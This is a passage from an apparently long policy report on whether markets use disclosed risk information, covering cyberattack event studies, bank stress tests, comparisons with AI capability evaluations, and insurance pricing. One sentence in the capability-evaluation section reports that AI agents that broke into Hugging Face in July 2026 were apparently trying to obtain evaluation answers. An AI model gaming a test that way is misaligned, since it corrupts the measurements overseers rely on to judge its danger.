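where A is the average scaled return, s is the spread of scaled returns around the incidents, and r is the average correlation. Take 100 companies with an average scaled return of −0.2. If nothing unusual happens to volatility and the companies are independent, s is 1, r is 0 and t is −2, which is just significant. If returns are 1.5 times as variable as usual around the attacks, t falls to −1.33. If the average correlation is also 0.01, it falls to −0.94.

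Maréchal and colleagues applied the full correction to 126 incidents at 48 companies. They subtracted the return predicted by the market, company size and the ratio of accounting value to market value. The remaining, or abnormal, return averaged −0.84%. Its t-value was −2.58 before the corrections and −1.23 after them, so the fall was no longer distinguishable from zero.

Even before correction, the evidence was weaker than the paper's introduction suggests. The introduction calls it significant "well below the 1% level", but the t-values in the results range from −1.86 to −2.58, and only −2.58 reaches the 1% level. The −0.89% average has a t-value of −1.95, just short of the 5% level. That average also compares each share only with its own usual return, so it still includes market-wide movements.

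### Which correction matters

The correction for volatility is well founded, since an attack can plausibly make a share more volatile without lowering its price. The correction for correlation is more doubtful here, because it was designed for events that affect many companies on the same days, such as a new law, and cyberattacks mostly happen on different days. If the 126 incidents fell at random over the sample's 2,219 trading days, only about one pair in 440 would have overlapping three-day windows. One company's return in 2015 is almost unrelated to another's in 2020, even if the two shares usually move together.

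However, a flaw in widely used software can expose many companies in the same week, and investors who read about one attack may sell the shares of similar companies. Maréchal and colleagues cite such spillovers as a reason for the correction, but these spillovers would justify allowing for correlation only between incidents that happen close together.

Without the correlation term, their result has a t-value between about −1.5 and −1.9, depending on whether n counts companies or incidents. The fall would still not be significant at the 5% level, but it would be much closer. Whether the term is included matters even more for the 776 news reports. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali describe neither correction in their method. Applying the full correlation term to their sample, with the average correlation of 0.012 that Maréchal and colleagues measured, would shrink their three-day t-value from −2.22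 to about −0.7. The t-value would hardly change if the incidents were nearly independent.

| Study | Incidents | Trading days | Average return | t-value before correction | t-value after both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 54 | 6 | −3.07% | −2.41 | Not reported |
| Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali | 776 | 3 | −0.30% | −2.22 | Not reported |
| Maréchal and colleagues | 126 | 3 | −0.84% | −2.58 | −1.23 |

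Attacks may still lower share prices despite the corrected t-value of −1.23, because the sample is too small to rule out an average fall of 1%. Step 1 of the correction also divides by each share's normal fluctuation, so a 4% fall in a volatile share counts for less than the same fall in a stable one. If attacks mainly hurt small companies with volatile shares, the scaled average will understate the damage to them.

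### Why the studies disagree

The studies count different events. After May 2024, companies were supposed to file under Item 1.05 only for attacks that management considered material, whereas the news reports include many attacks with little effect on the company. Only 18 of the 776 were in the more severe categories of the database that Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali used. The average fall should therefore be larger in Block's sample, even if investors reacted the same way in both.

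The samples also contain different companies. Maréchal and colleagues followed common practice and excluded companies worth less than $300 million, because prices of rarely traded shares are unreliable. That may have removed some of the companies with the most to lose, since the same loss is a larger share of a smaller company's value. For example, a $50 million loss is 10% of the value of a company worth $500 million, but only 0.025% of one worth $200 billion.

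The kind of attack may matter too. Katherine Campbell, Gordon and colleagues found in 2003 that shares fell when attackers reached confidential data, but not significantly after other breaches. Maréchal and colleagues found that data breaches lowered share prices by about 1.2% to 1.3%, while no other type of incident had a significant effect. But they tested 11 types, so even if none had any effect, there would be a 43% chance that at least one would look significant at the 5% level, assuming the tests were independent. The earlier study makes the result for data breaches more credible.

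The finding that healthcare companies are especially vulnerable deserves less weight. The estimated fall of 5.2% has a t-value of only −1.59. The extra effect of a data breach at a healthcare company was −7.07% by one estimation method and −0.25% by the other.

The evidence suggests that serious attacks lower small companies' share prices by several per cent, and that the typical attack on a large company moves its share price by less than 1%, if at all. The first conclusion rests on few filings, and the second on tests that can't rule out zero effect.

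### Whether the reporting rule adds anything

None of these results measures the effect of the reporting duty. Investors learned of hundreds of attacks between 2012 and 2022 from the news, before Item 1.05 existed. If a company's share price falls as much after a newspaper reports an attack as it would after the company files a Form 8-K, the rule has changed the source of the information but not the price. To isolate the rule's effect, researchers would have to compare similar attacks before and after it took effect, or companies that had to report with companies that did not.

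The rule probably adds the most information about companies that journalists rarely cover. When an attack locks a large bank's customers out of their accounts, they notice within hours and the press reports it. An attack on a small manufacturer might never make the news without a filing. Block found larger falls among small companies, which fits this explanation but also fits the simpler one that an attack costs a small company a larger share of its value.

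Comparing reports under Item 1.05 with voluntary reports of similar attacks would also help. If investors trust management's judgement, shares should fall more after an Item 1.05 report. If shares fall equally after both, investors either disregard the type of filing or had already worked out how serious the attack was.

### Attempts to repeal the rule

Banking groups petitioned the SEC in 2025 to abolish the requirement. According to LexBlog, they argued that public reports conflict with confidential reporting meant to protect critical infrastructure, that the procedure for delaying a report interferes with investigations, and that companies struggle to tell mandatory reports from voluntary ones. Twenty-six companies used the voluntary item, which suggests that Gerding's guidance reduced this confusion. The conflict with confidential reporting is harder to remove, and California chose to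 keep its AI incident reports confidential.

In January 2026, SEC chair Paul Atkins ordered a review of Regulation S-K, which includes the risk-factor requirement. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, he complained that the regulation produces a great deal of immaterial information alongside what is material, and he invited comments until 13 April.

According to freewritings.law, five trade associations responded on 10 April by asking the SEC to rescind Item 1.05 and a companion rule on how companies manage cyber risk. Failing that, they asked it to narrow both rules and protect companies from liability for forward-looking statements about cybersecurity. SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) proposes the same changes to the parallel rules for foreign companies.

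The SEC has since moved against other disclosure rules. In May it proposed rescinding its climate-related disclosure requirements (SEC, 2026). In November it proposed changes to its executive pay disclosure rules that WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026) calls the most sweeping since 2006. As of December 2026, it does not appear to have proposed changing Item 1.05, so companies must still report material attacks. If the SEC repealed the item, companies could still report attacks voluntarily, but investors would no longer know whether a silent company had judged its attack immaterial or had chosen not to disclose it.

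## Do markets use the published results of official risk tests?

Companies write their own risk warnings, and investors sometimes take months to react to them. A regulator can instead test companies and publish the results. Bank regulators have done this since 2009 with stress tests, which estimate how much a bank would lose in a severe recession. Stress tests are the closest financial precedent for AI capability evaluations, because both are meant to show what would happen in conditions that have not yet occurred. Investors use stress test results, especially when the results include more than a pass or fail and when it is clear what regulators will do about a bad result.

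### From a scenario to a capital ratio

A stress test starts with an imagined recession. In the harshest scenario that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, used in 2013, output fell by almost 5%, unemployment rose to 12%, share prices fell by more than half and property prices dropped by more than 20%. Goldstein and Sapra (2013), in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*, describe what follows. The Federal Reserve uses data from each bank and its own models to project the bank's income and losses, and then works out how much capital would be left. Capital is the shareholders' stake in the bank, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Slightly simplified, the result is

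Capital ratio after stress = (capital + income − losses − dividends) ÷ risk-weighted assets

where risk-weighted assets are the bank's loans and investments, with risky ones counting for more. Take a bank with $10 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 10%. If it loses $9 billion in the scenario, earns $3 billion and pays $1 billion in dividends, it ends with $3 billion, or 3%. If the regulator requires 4.5%, the bank is $1.5 billion short and must raise capital or pay out less to shareholders.

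Ordinary bank inspections focus on past losses, cover one bank at a time and stay confidential. A stress test puts every bank through the same scenario, so investors can compare the results.

### What investors had already guessed in 2009

The first American test took place during a financial panic. In February 2009, regulators announced that they would test the 19 largest banks, which held about two-thirds of the country's bank assets. On 7 May they reported that ten of them needed a total of $75 billion more capital. The government had promised to supply capital to any bank that could not raise it privately.

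Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, compared abnormal returns for the nine listed banks that turned out to need capital with those for the nine that did not.

| Three-day window in 2009 | What investors learned | Banks that needed capital | Banks that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–11 February | There would be a test | −1.2% | −1.3% |
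| 23–25 February | How the government would use the results | +24.6% | +1.9% |
| 6–8 May | The results | +12.8% | +3.1% |

In late February, Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke indicated to Congress that the government would not use the test as a reason to nationalise banks, and the Treasury published the terms on which it would supply capital. Shares in the weak banks soared, while shares in the other banks hardly moved. The results were still more than two months away, so investors must already have had a good idea of which banks were weak.

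The weak banks' shares rose again when the results came out, apparently because the $75 billion shortfall was less than the $100–200 billion analysts had expected. Peristiani and his co-authors then tested whether the size of each bank's shortfall was news to investors. They used each bank's return in late February to measure what investors had expected, reasoning that only banks likely to fall short would gain from Bernanke's reassurance. Among banks with the same February return, those with a shortfall larger by 1% of assets had returns about 1.1 percentage points lower in May. They concluded that investors had known which banks lacked capital but not how much.

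The evidence about the size of the shortfalls is weaker than the evidence about which banks had one. It rests on 18 banks, and a bank's shortfall is not significantly related to its May return unless the calculation includes the February returns. The February returns may also measure something other than expectations, such as how sharply a nearly insolvent bank's shares respond to any good news. The abnormal returns in the table are probably also too large, because the researchers estimated each share's sensitivity to the market from 2006 and 2007 data, before the crisis, and a bank's shares become more sensitive as its capital shrinks.

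Creditors reacted too. In late February, the cost of insuring the weak banks' debt against default fell by 0.29 to 0.45 percentage points relative to the other banks. The Treasury's terms mattered mainly to shareholders, because new shares would dilute their stakes, so creditors were probably responding to the news about nationalisation. Investors seem to have cared at least as much about what the government would do with the results as about the results themselves.

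### Later American tests

The Federal Reserve made stress tests annual in 2011. An ordinary event study can miss the news in their results because it averages returns across banks, so good news about one can cancel out bad news about another. In *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2015) measured the size of each abnormal return, regardless of direction. A 3% rise in one share and a 3% fall in another average to zero, but their average size is 3%. Shares also move on days without news, so the researchers compared the size around each release with the size in an ordinary three-day period.

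| Large banks, eight releases from 2011 to 2015 | Ordinary three days | Around the results | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 1.31% | 2.04% | 0.73 points |
| Not tested | 1.48% | 1.68% | 0.20 points |

A difference-in-differences study would subtract the second increase from the first, leaving about half a percentage point. This may understate the effect, because investors also seem to learn about untested banks from the results. Among untested banks, those whose shares usually moved with the tested banks' shares reacted more than the others.

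Trading volume supports the same conclusion. Around these eight releases, investors traded an extra 0.71% of the tested banks' shares and an extra 0.12% of the other banks' shares. Share prices moved most at banks that had more debt or had lost heavily in the financial crisis. The cost of insuring bank debt barely reacted to releases after 2009, perhaps because creditors thought the scenarios were very unlikely.

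A larger price movement shows that investors learned something, but not that the new price was more accurate. There is some separate evidence that outsiders agreed more about banks' condition. *Stress testing programs and credit risk opacity of banks* examined tests from 2009 to 2019 and found that credit rating agencies disagreed less about banks after the American results came out.

### Europe's failed test and its successor

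European regulators published their first bank-by-bank results in July 2010. Only seven of 91 banks failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland passed. Four months later, Ireland agreed to an €85 billion rescue programme, including up to €35 billion for its banks. The test also counted losses on the government bonds that banks held for trading but not on those they planned to keep until repayment, even though investors feared at the time that governments would default.

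Investors learn very little from a pass if the test misses most unsound banks. Suppose investors think 10% of banks are unsound. If a test catches 80% of unsound banks and passes every sound one, a pass lowers the chance that a bank is unsound from 10% to about 2%. If the test catches only 20% of unsound banks, a pass lowers the chance to about 8%. Goldstein and Sapra report that many people believed the 2010 EU-wide test lacked credibility. *Information Value of EU-wide Stress Tests*, a master's thesis by Alves covering 49 banks, found no market reaction to that test's results, although a study of that size could miss a small one.

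In 2011 a new regulator, the European Banking Authority, published about 3,400 figures for each of the 90 banks in its risk test. Investors who distrusted its conclusions could check a bank's loans and bonds and apply their own assumptions. Petrella and Resti (2013), in *Supervisors as Information Producers*, found that share prices reacted significantly to the results, which investors had not been able to anticipate.

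Petrella and Resti found that abnormal returns were also related to how badly each bank fared in the simulated downturn, so investors were using the test itself as well as the new facts released with it about what banks owned. If investors had reacted only to those facts, regulators could have published them and kept the simulations confidential, as Bianchi explains in *The Reasons Why the 2011 Stress Tests Did Work*.

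They were not necessarily right to trust it. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed comfortably in July 2011 and needed a government rescue that October.

Banks that did poorly in the European stress tests have on average lost value and become more volatile, according to the ECB (2022), the euro area's central bank. The reaction was larger in uncertain periods. But in *Regulatory stress testing and bank performance*, Ahnert counted 361 passes (92%) and only 31 fails in a sample of share-price reactions to stress tests, so investors have to look at the detailed figures to tell most banks apart.

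In *Stress testing banks*, Vena (2017) compared tests in several countries and concluded that they calm a panic only if the scenario is severe but plausible and there is a credible way to recapitalise weak banks. The American test of 2009 met both conditions. Flannery and his co-authors note that the ten banks with shortfalls, together with several others, raised $100 billion of common equity afterward.

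### How publishing results could do harm

Goldstein and Sapra favour publishing stress-test results but warn that it can make banks and investors behave worse. A bank that knows regulators will publish its result has a reason to choose loans that look good in the test. Suppose the regulator's model projects a 3% loss on business loans and a 5% loss on mortgages, while the bank expects the reverse. The bank can improve its result by making more business loans, even though it expects to lose more on them. If every bank copies the regulator's model, they will all overlook the risks that the model misses.

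Flannery and his co-authors tested whether large banks between 2013 and 2015 moved away from the kinds of loan for which the Federal Reserve projected higher losses than the banks did. They compared the Federal Reserve's projections with those the banks published for the same scenario, and found no consistent shift. However, the data covered only broad categories, so a bank could have replaced safe business loans with risky ones without changing its total business lending.

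Published results could also discourage investors from doing their own research, since they gain less from studying a bank if the regulator is about to reveal its condition. Share prices would then be less useful to regulators, who use them as a warning. The fall in Citigroup's share price in November 2008, for example, informed the government's decision to support the bank. But published results also remove some of the risk of trading a bank's shares, which can encourage investors to act on what they know. Goldstein and Sapra therefore suggest that regulators focus on publishing facts that investors cannot discover themselves.

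After 2009, the tested banks gained about four more analysts each than other large banks did, and the analysts' earnings forecasts did not become less accurate. This is only indirect evidence about the traders in Goldstein and Sapra's argument, who may do private research that no database records.

Runs are the most serious danger. A depositor who expects others to withdraw their money has good reason to withdraw hers first, even if she thinks the bank is sound. A mistaken bad result could therefore destroy a bank that would otherwise have survived. Money and Banking's *Transparent stress tests?* describes how Congress published the names of banks that had borrowed from a new government rescue fund in 1932. Banks became reluctant to borrow in case they looked weak, and a bigger wave of failures followed. A bank known to be weak may also be unable to share its risks with other banks, much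 as someone certain to make a claim cannot buy insurance.

Goldstein and Sapra's remedy for runs is to announce a bank's bad result together with the plan for fixing the problem, as regulators did in 2009. Banks that did badly in later American tests did not borrow significantly less from other financial firms or pay more for the loans, but those tests took place in calm years, when few banks failed and most had plenty of cash. *The dark side of stress tests* (2018) presents a theoretical model in which disclosure lowers expected risk-adjusted profits at a substantial share of banks, especially those most important to the financial system, and finds support for it in the European tests of 2011 and 2014. There is little evidence so far that publishing results has done serious damage, but nobody has observed how it would affect a weak bank in a panic without a government guarantee.

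### Should banks see the model?

Goldstein and Sapra advised regulators not to give banks the full model, so that banks could not simply prepare for the test. The Federal Reserve has since moved the other way. Its results had become more expensive for banks in 2020, when it began using them to set each bank's capital buffer:

Buffer = projected fall in the capital ratio + one year of planned dividends (at least 2.5% of risk-weighted assets)

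In the example above, losses and income lower the ratio by six points, from 10% to 4%, and dividends add one point, so the buffer is 7%. With the ordinary minimum of 4.5%, the bank needs capital of 11.5%, or $11.5 billion. A small change in a model that the bank has never seen could raise that figure by hundreds of millions of dollars.

Banking groups sued the Federal Reserve in December 2024, objecting that it set these requirements without letting the public comment on its models and scenarios. In April 2025, the Federal Reserve proposed averaging two years of results to make the buffers steadier. In October, it proposed publishing the models for public comment and inviting comments on each year's scenarios before using them. In February 2026, it decided to leave the buffers unchanged until 2027 so it could first consider the comments and correct the models.

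Publication lets outsiders find mistakes and helps investors judge a result by showing how the regulator reached it. It also shows a bank exactly which loans are riskier than the model estimates. The studies that found little gaming cover years when banks had to guess which loans these were, so they are weak evidence of how banks will behave once they can look it up. The pause in 2026 creates a useful comparison. If prices reacted less to that year's results than to earlier ones, investors had probably been responding largely to the effect on capital requirements.

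### How capability evaluations differ

The Federal Reserve runs its own models on data that banks must supply, and investors can compare the Fed's projections with the banks' own. An AI developer mostly chooses, runs and reports its own tests, and SB 53 does not require an outside evaluator. Investors therefore have no official result to compare with the developer's.

Stress tests also measure banks on a common scale, so a capital ratio of 6% after stress is better than 4% for any bank in the same test. Suppose one AI developer reports that its model completed 40% of a set of cyberattack tasks and another reports 60%. An investor cannot tell which model is more dangerous unless both developers used the same tasks, number of attempts and safeguards. SB 53 lets each developer make these choices in its own framework.

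The consequences of a bad result are also less certain for an AI developer than for a bank. A bank that falls short must raise capital or restrict its dividends. An AI developer must follow its published framework, so a bad result triggers whatever the developer promised to do, which can be open to dispute. After the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about what OpenAI had promised.

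Both kinds of test can stop measuring what they once did. Banks may learn to choose loans that suit the test's model, but regulators can write a harsher scenario each year and still report a capital ratio. Once AI models can complete every task in an evaluation, developers need new tasks, and scores on the old and new versions are not comparable. A model may also obtain the answers, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were apparently trying to do. A high score obtained that way would not measure the skill being tested.

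Finally, a stress test reports its result in money, while a capability evaluation usually reports a success rate. To price that rate, an investor needs something like

Yearly cost to the developer = attacks attempted × success rate × damage per success × share the developer pays

Suppose criminals attempt ten attacks a year using a model, 40% of the attacks succeed, and each success does $50 million of damage. The total damage is $200 million a year. The developer's cost is $2 million if it has to pay 1% of the damage and $100 million if it has to pay half. The evaluation measures only the 40% success rate, not the number of attacks, the damage from each, or the share the developer has to pay.

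## What do insurers do with risk information that others must disclose?

An AI capability evaluation leaves out most of the numbers an insurer would need to price cyberattack coverage. Insurers of houses and computer networks have needed similar numbers for decades, and have obtained them mostly from their own claims, disaster simulations and customer questionnaires. They have seldom obtained them from reports that the law required others to publish.

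### How an insurer builds a premium

*Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, by Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, reproduces a simple calculation from an insurer that covered small businesses. The insurer put the chance of a computer attack at 0.20% a year and the average cost at $49,800, which gives an expected loss of $99.60. It wanted to keep 35% of the premium, so it charged $99.60 ÷ 0.65, or $153.

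A fuller version of the calculation is

Premium = (frequency × severity + capital cost + uncertainty loading) ÷ (1 − expense share)

Frequency is the expected number of claims a year, and severity is the average cost of a claim. The insurer must hold capital in case claims exceed the average, and its investors want a return on that capital. The uncertainty loading is an extra charge in case the insurer has underestimated the risk. Expenses, such as agents' commissions, are usually a share of the premium.

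Suppose a company has a 2% yearly chance of a $500,000 loss, so expected claims are $10,000. The insurer adds $2,000 for the cost of capital and a $1,500 uncertainty loading, and expenses take 30% of the premium. The premium is therefore $13,500 ÷ 0.70, or about $19,300. If a trustworthy report confirms the 2% estimate, the insurer can drop the uncertainty loading and charge about $17,100. Disclosure can therefore lower a premium even when it doesn't lower the insurer's estimate of the risk.

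If the report instead shows that the chance is 4%, the insurer has four possible responses:

- **Reprice.** With the other costs unchanged, the premium rises to about $33,600.
- **Demand safeguards.** If secure backups would halve the chance of a loss, the insurer can require them and keep the old premium.
- **Limit or exclude.** Capping the payout at $250,000 brings expected claims back to $10,000. An exclusion for the kind of attack in the report would also reduce them.
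- **Withdraw.** The insurer may refuse cover if it can't estimate the risk, if a regulator won't approve the premium it needs, or if too many customers could claim at once.

### When disclosure helps insurance and when it destroys it

Disclosure helps most when customers know more about their own risk than the insurer does. Suppose half the owners in a town expect $1,000 of claims a year and half expect $3,000. If we ignore expenses, an insurer that can't tell them apart charges everyone $2,000. If the safer owners will pay at most $1,500, they leave. The remaining customers cost $3,000 each, so the premium has to rise to $3,000. This is adverse selection, in which the price attracts the customers most likely to claim and drives away the rest. If a law requires every owner to reveal their risk, the insurer can charge the safer owners $1,000 and they can buy cover again.

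But disclosure can also make insurance impossible, as the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971. Suppose two owners each have $160,000, and one of them will lose $120,000 to a landslide next year, but neither knows which. If they agree to share the loss, each ends up with $100,000 for certain. If a geologist publishes the name of the unlucky owner before they agree, the other has no reason to share, so one ends up with $160,000 and the other with $40,000.

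The total loss is the same, but each owner now faces a gamble before the report comes out. Suppose each owner values wealth by its square root, a common way to represent dislike of risk. An even chance of $160,000 or $40,000 is then worth (400 + 200) ÷ 2 = 300, the same as a certain $90,000. The average outcome is $100,000, so publication makes each owner worse off by the equivalent of $10,000. Goldstein and Sapra's weak banks had the same problem, because they could not share their risks once everybody knew they were weak.

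The result changes if the owners can use the information. If a $20,000 wall would stop the landslide, the report saves $100,000 in total, and both owners would want the geologist to publish it. They could also sign their agreement before reading the report. But most property and cyber policies last only a year, so even a customer who buys cover before the bad news faces a higher premium at renewal.

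### How flood insurance prices a house

The National Flood Insurance Program used to rely heavily on public flood maps, basing premiums largely on a house's flood zone and its height relative to the expected flood level. According to GAO's *Flood Insurance* (2023), an audit for Congress, $250,000 of cover cost the same for a $250,000 house as for a $5 million one. A flood would have to destroy the cheaper house to cause a $250,000 loss, while damage equal to 5% of the expensive house's value would be enough, so owners of modest houses tended to pay too much.

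In October 2021 FEMA, which runs the programme, began to replace this method with Risk Rating 2.0. It worked in four steps:

1. FEMA grouped American single-family homes with similar risk factors.
2. It used several catastrophe models, programs that simulate many possible floods, to estimate each group's average yearly loss.
3. It checked whether the programme's own claims from 1992 to mid-2018 fell within the range the models produced, and adjusted the estimates.
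4. It added expenses, reinsurance and a charge for the risk the programme keeps, then divided the total among individual houses according to features such as elevation, distance from water, foundation and rebuilding cost.

None of these steps requires a seller's disclosure form. The new method doesn't use the flood zone, so the answer to the main question on many of those forms no longer affects the premium. The zone still determines which borrowers must buy a policy. The programme also has its own record of past claims. A seller could add new information by reporting damage that the owner repaired without making a claim, and South Carolina's form now includes a question about such damage.

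FEMA gives policyholders discounts of 5% to 45% if their community manages flood risk well, and hazard disclosure is one of the activities that earn a community credit towards the discount. GAO found that 15 of the 19 eligible activities, including disclosure, did not reduce the likely damage to houses already insured. It concluded that the risk did not justify the discounts and that policyholders elsewhere were paying for them. This is compatible with Lee's finding that disclosure laws reduced flood damage, because those laws seem to have worked by steering new residents and buildings away from flood-prone areas over many years, whereas a policy covers an existing house for one year.

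### When the insurer knows the risk but cannot charge for it

Congress forbids FEMA to raise most flood premiums by more than 18% a year. GAO gives the example of a household that was paying $1,017 when the new method put its full premium at $2,200. The cap allowed FEMA to charge only $1,200 in the first year. With increases of 18% a year, the household would pay the full premium in the fifth year, provided that premium stayed at $2,200.

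In December 2022 the median flood insurance premium was $689, but covering the full risk would have required $1,288. About a third of policyholders were already paying the full amount, while 9% would have needed increases of more than 300% to reach it. GAO estimated that it would take until 2037 for 95% of policies to reach full price, and that the programme would collect $27 billion too little in the meantime. The legal cap on premium increases can be identified as the cause of this gap without statistical methods, because FEMA calculates both prices and the law sets the difference. A researcher who found that flood premiums barely responded to new information could easily conclude that the insurer was indifferent to it, when the cap was the cause.

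The cap also keeps private insurers from competing for many houses, even if they measure the risk well, because they would generally have to charge more than the programme does to make a profit on them.

### Why premiums for the same risk rose

Private home insurers have more freedom to reprice, and their premiums have risen most where disasters are most likely. Keys and Mulder (2024), in *Property Insurance and Disaster Risk*, inferred 74 million premiums from US mortgage records for 2014 to 2024. Many borrowers make one monthly payment that covers the loan, property tax and insurance, so subtracting the loan payment and the tax leaves the premium.

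The average premium rose from $1,690 in 2017 to $2,750 in 2024, an increase of 28% after inflation. Keys and Mulder also compared postcodes with different expected losses from disasters such as hurricanes, wildfires and hail. After adjusting for building values and other differences, they found that premiums in a postcode one standard deviation riskier than another were about $220 higher in 2017 and $615 higher in 2024. They used the same 2023 risk estimates for every year, so the increase reflects a higher price for the same measured risk.

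Much of the change came from reinsurance, the cover that insurers buy against their own largest losses. Reinsurance prices for American disasters roughly doubled between 2018 and 2024. Keys and Mulder's model of how this reaches a homeowner simplifies to

Premium = cover × chance of loss × (1 + markup × catastrophe share)

The markup is the percentage by which the reinsurer's price exceeds its expected claims. The catastrophe share is the share of a house's expected losses that come in disasters large enough to trigger reinsurance. Two houses might each have $400,000 of cover and a 0.5% yearly chance of total loss, so each has an expected yearly loss of $2,000. The first is mainly exposed to kitchen fires and has a catastrophe share of 10%, while the second stands on a hurricane coast and has a share of 80%. If the insurer adds a markup of 100% to the catastrophe share of each house's expected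 loss, the premiums are $2,200 and $3,600. If the markup doubles, they rise to $2,400 and $5,200, although neither house has become riskier. An insurer therefore also needs to know whether a customer's losses will coincide with other customers' losses, which a disclosure about a single house does not show.

Keys and Mulder isolated the effect of reinsurance by comparing postcodes with similar expected losses but different exposure to disasters that hit a whole state at once. They estimate that the rise in reinsurance prices added $425 to the 2024 premium in the most exposed tenth of postcodes, about 45% of the increase in the price of disaster risk there. Insurers also cancelled more policies in the most exposed counties, so some withdrew as well as raising prices.

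This is reasonably good causal evidence. Like any difference-in-differences study, this one assumes that premiums in the two kinds of postcode would otherwise have moved in parallel. But the gap between them narrowed when reinsurance prices fell in the late 2010s and widened when they rose after 2020, which a gradual trend would be unlikely to produce. The result also held when the researchers left out Florida, where industry participants blame fraudulent claims for part of the rise. One weakness is that the researchers could not see how much cover each household bought, so they had to use building values and insurance quotes instead.

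Keys and Mulder also estimate that the reinsurance shock reduced house prices in those postcodes by nearly $44,000. An extra $425 a year is worth only $8,500 at a discount rate of 5%, and it would justify the fall only if buyers discounted future premiums at about 1%. Buyers may expect premiums to keep rising, or they may treat a high premium as a warning about the house. Prices fell more where First Street's models predict that disasters will worsen, which fits both explanations. An insurer's quote can thus inform buyers about a hazard, and it is harder to overlook than a disclosure form because buyers have to pay the premium.

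### California's wildfire scores

Insurers also compete to know more than each other. In the town where owners cost either $1,000 or $3,000 a year, suppose one insurer has a model that tells them apart and a rival charges everyone $2,000. The first insurer can attract all the safer owners by offering them cover for $1,100. The rival keeps the risky ones and loses $1,000 on each. Research by Boomhower and colleagues, cited by Keys and Mulder, found that Californian insurers with more sophisticated wildfire models priced the risk differently from other insurers, and that this could let them attract the safer houses. A required public score would mainly help the insurer with the poorer model.

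California has long restricted how insurers can use such models. In 1988, voters required home insurers to get the state insurance commissioner's approval for their rates. For decades, insurers had to base the wildfire part of their overall rates on past losses. They could use wildfire scores to charge some houses more than others, but they could not raise overall rates because a model predicted worse fires. At the end of 2024, the state began letting insurers use catastrophe models and some reinsurance costs to set overall rates, in exchange for commitments to cover more homes in fire-prone areas.

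State Farm, the largest home insurer in California, stopped accepting new homeowners in 2023. It blamed construction costs, growing exposure to catastrophes and the reinsurance market. The restrictions on rates probably contributed, since an insurer that can charge enough has less reason to leave, but the sequence of events doesn't show how much. Other research that Keys and Mulder cite found that state regulation makes it hard for insurers to adjust rates, so customers in some places end up paying for risk in others.

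A separate California regulation, from 2022, requires insurers that use wildfire scores to tell homeowners their score, explain what would improve it and let them appeal. These insurers must also reduce premiums for safeguards such as a fire-resistant roof or a strip around the house cleared of anything that can burn. If clearing the strip reduced expected claims by $200 a year and there were no discount, the owner would pay for the work and the insurer would keep the $200. But the regulation doesn't set the size of the discounts, and an insurer can still refuse to cover the house.

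### What breach notices gave cyber insurers

Cyber insurance began before any law made companies disclose data breaches. According to getAbstract's summary of a history by Josephine Wolff, AIG began selling a policy in 1997 with premiums starting at $2,500 a year and a 25% discount for companies with a security certificate. The policy's creator had little claims data to base either figure on.

California enacted the first breach-notification law in 2002, and every other state has followed, according to JD Supra's *California Imposes New Data Breach Notification Requirements*. These laws require a company to tell people when somebody has obtained their personal data, and some also require a report to the state. In California, a company must send the Attorney General a sample of its notice if the breach affects more than 500 residents. Since January 2026, the deadline has been 15 days after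 the company notifies those residents.

Breach notification laws gave companies a new reason to buy insurance, because after a breach they now had to pay for letters, lawyers and often credit monitoring, which cyber policies commonly cover. Publicity also made lawsuits more likely. Insurers themselves hold a great deal of personal data, and Insurance Journal's *Security Breach Laws Should Concern Insurers, NAMIC Says* (2005) reported that a trade association was warning them about the threats the laws posed.

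It is harder to show how much the laws increased demand. American cyber premiums rose from less than $1 billion in 2012 to $4.6 billion in 2021, but in those years companies also came to depend more on computers, and attacks became more costly. A committee of AFCEA, an association for communications and electronics professionals, observed that interest in cyber insurance faded when breaches dropped out of the news. That fits the idea that publicity drives sales, but it is only an impression. A difference-in-differences study using the states' different adoption dates would be difficult because a company must generally follow the law of each state where its customers live. A national retailer based in a state without a law would still have had to notify its Californian customers, so it would make a poor control.

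Breach notices are also of limited use in setting premiums. Insurers can use them to count breaches, but to calculate a frequency they also need to know how many similar companies had no breach. The notices seldom include what the breach cost. The counts can also mislead, because the number of notices rises when a state widens its definition of personal data, even if attackers are no more successful.

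### What insurers told their regulators

*Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined how insurers set prices. American insurers must file many of their policies and rate formulas with state regulators, who make them public. The researchers read 235 sets of documents filed in New York, Pennsylvania and California between 2007 and 2017, 56 of which explained how the insurer had chosen its premiums.

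Many insurers admitted they had no reliable data. One had received no cyber claims in three years. Another used ten years of claims against people who manage other people's money to estimate how fast cyber losses would grow, because it expected the two kinds of cover to develop similarly. A third took the frequency of attacks partly from a 2011 survey and their cost partly from a 2003 business review article. Several relied on their underwriters' judgement.

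Other insurers based their rates on competitors' rates. Rate filings are public, so this may be the clearest case of cyber insurers using information that the law required others to disclose. Copying is sensible if the first insurer had good data, but if it was guessing, later insurers repeated the guess, and their similar prices made it look better founded than it was.

The filings the researchers quote don't cite breach notices as a source, although some of the industry reports that insurers used may have drawn on those notices. By 2017, 14 years after the first notification law took effect, public notices had evidently not given these insurers enough information to set prices. Insurers of AI risks now face the same difficulty.

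Insurers instead asked applicants directly. Almost all the questionnaires included questions about past security incidents, and one formula multiplied the premium by a factor for past claims. An applicant who conceals an incident risks losing cover, so the answers are probably more candid than a public statement. They can also include incidents that no law required the company to publish.

The answers often affected the price. Of the 69 rate schedules, 39 adjusted the premium for the customer's security practices, while 15 charged every customer a flat rate. One California insurer asked whether the applicant had a written security policy and whether it reviewed the policy every year. Answering yes to both lowered the premium by 10% to 20%, and answering no to both raised it by 10% to 20%. But most such questions asked only whether a policy existed, not what was in it. Only one questionnaire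 asked how much the company spent on security.

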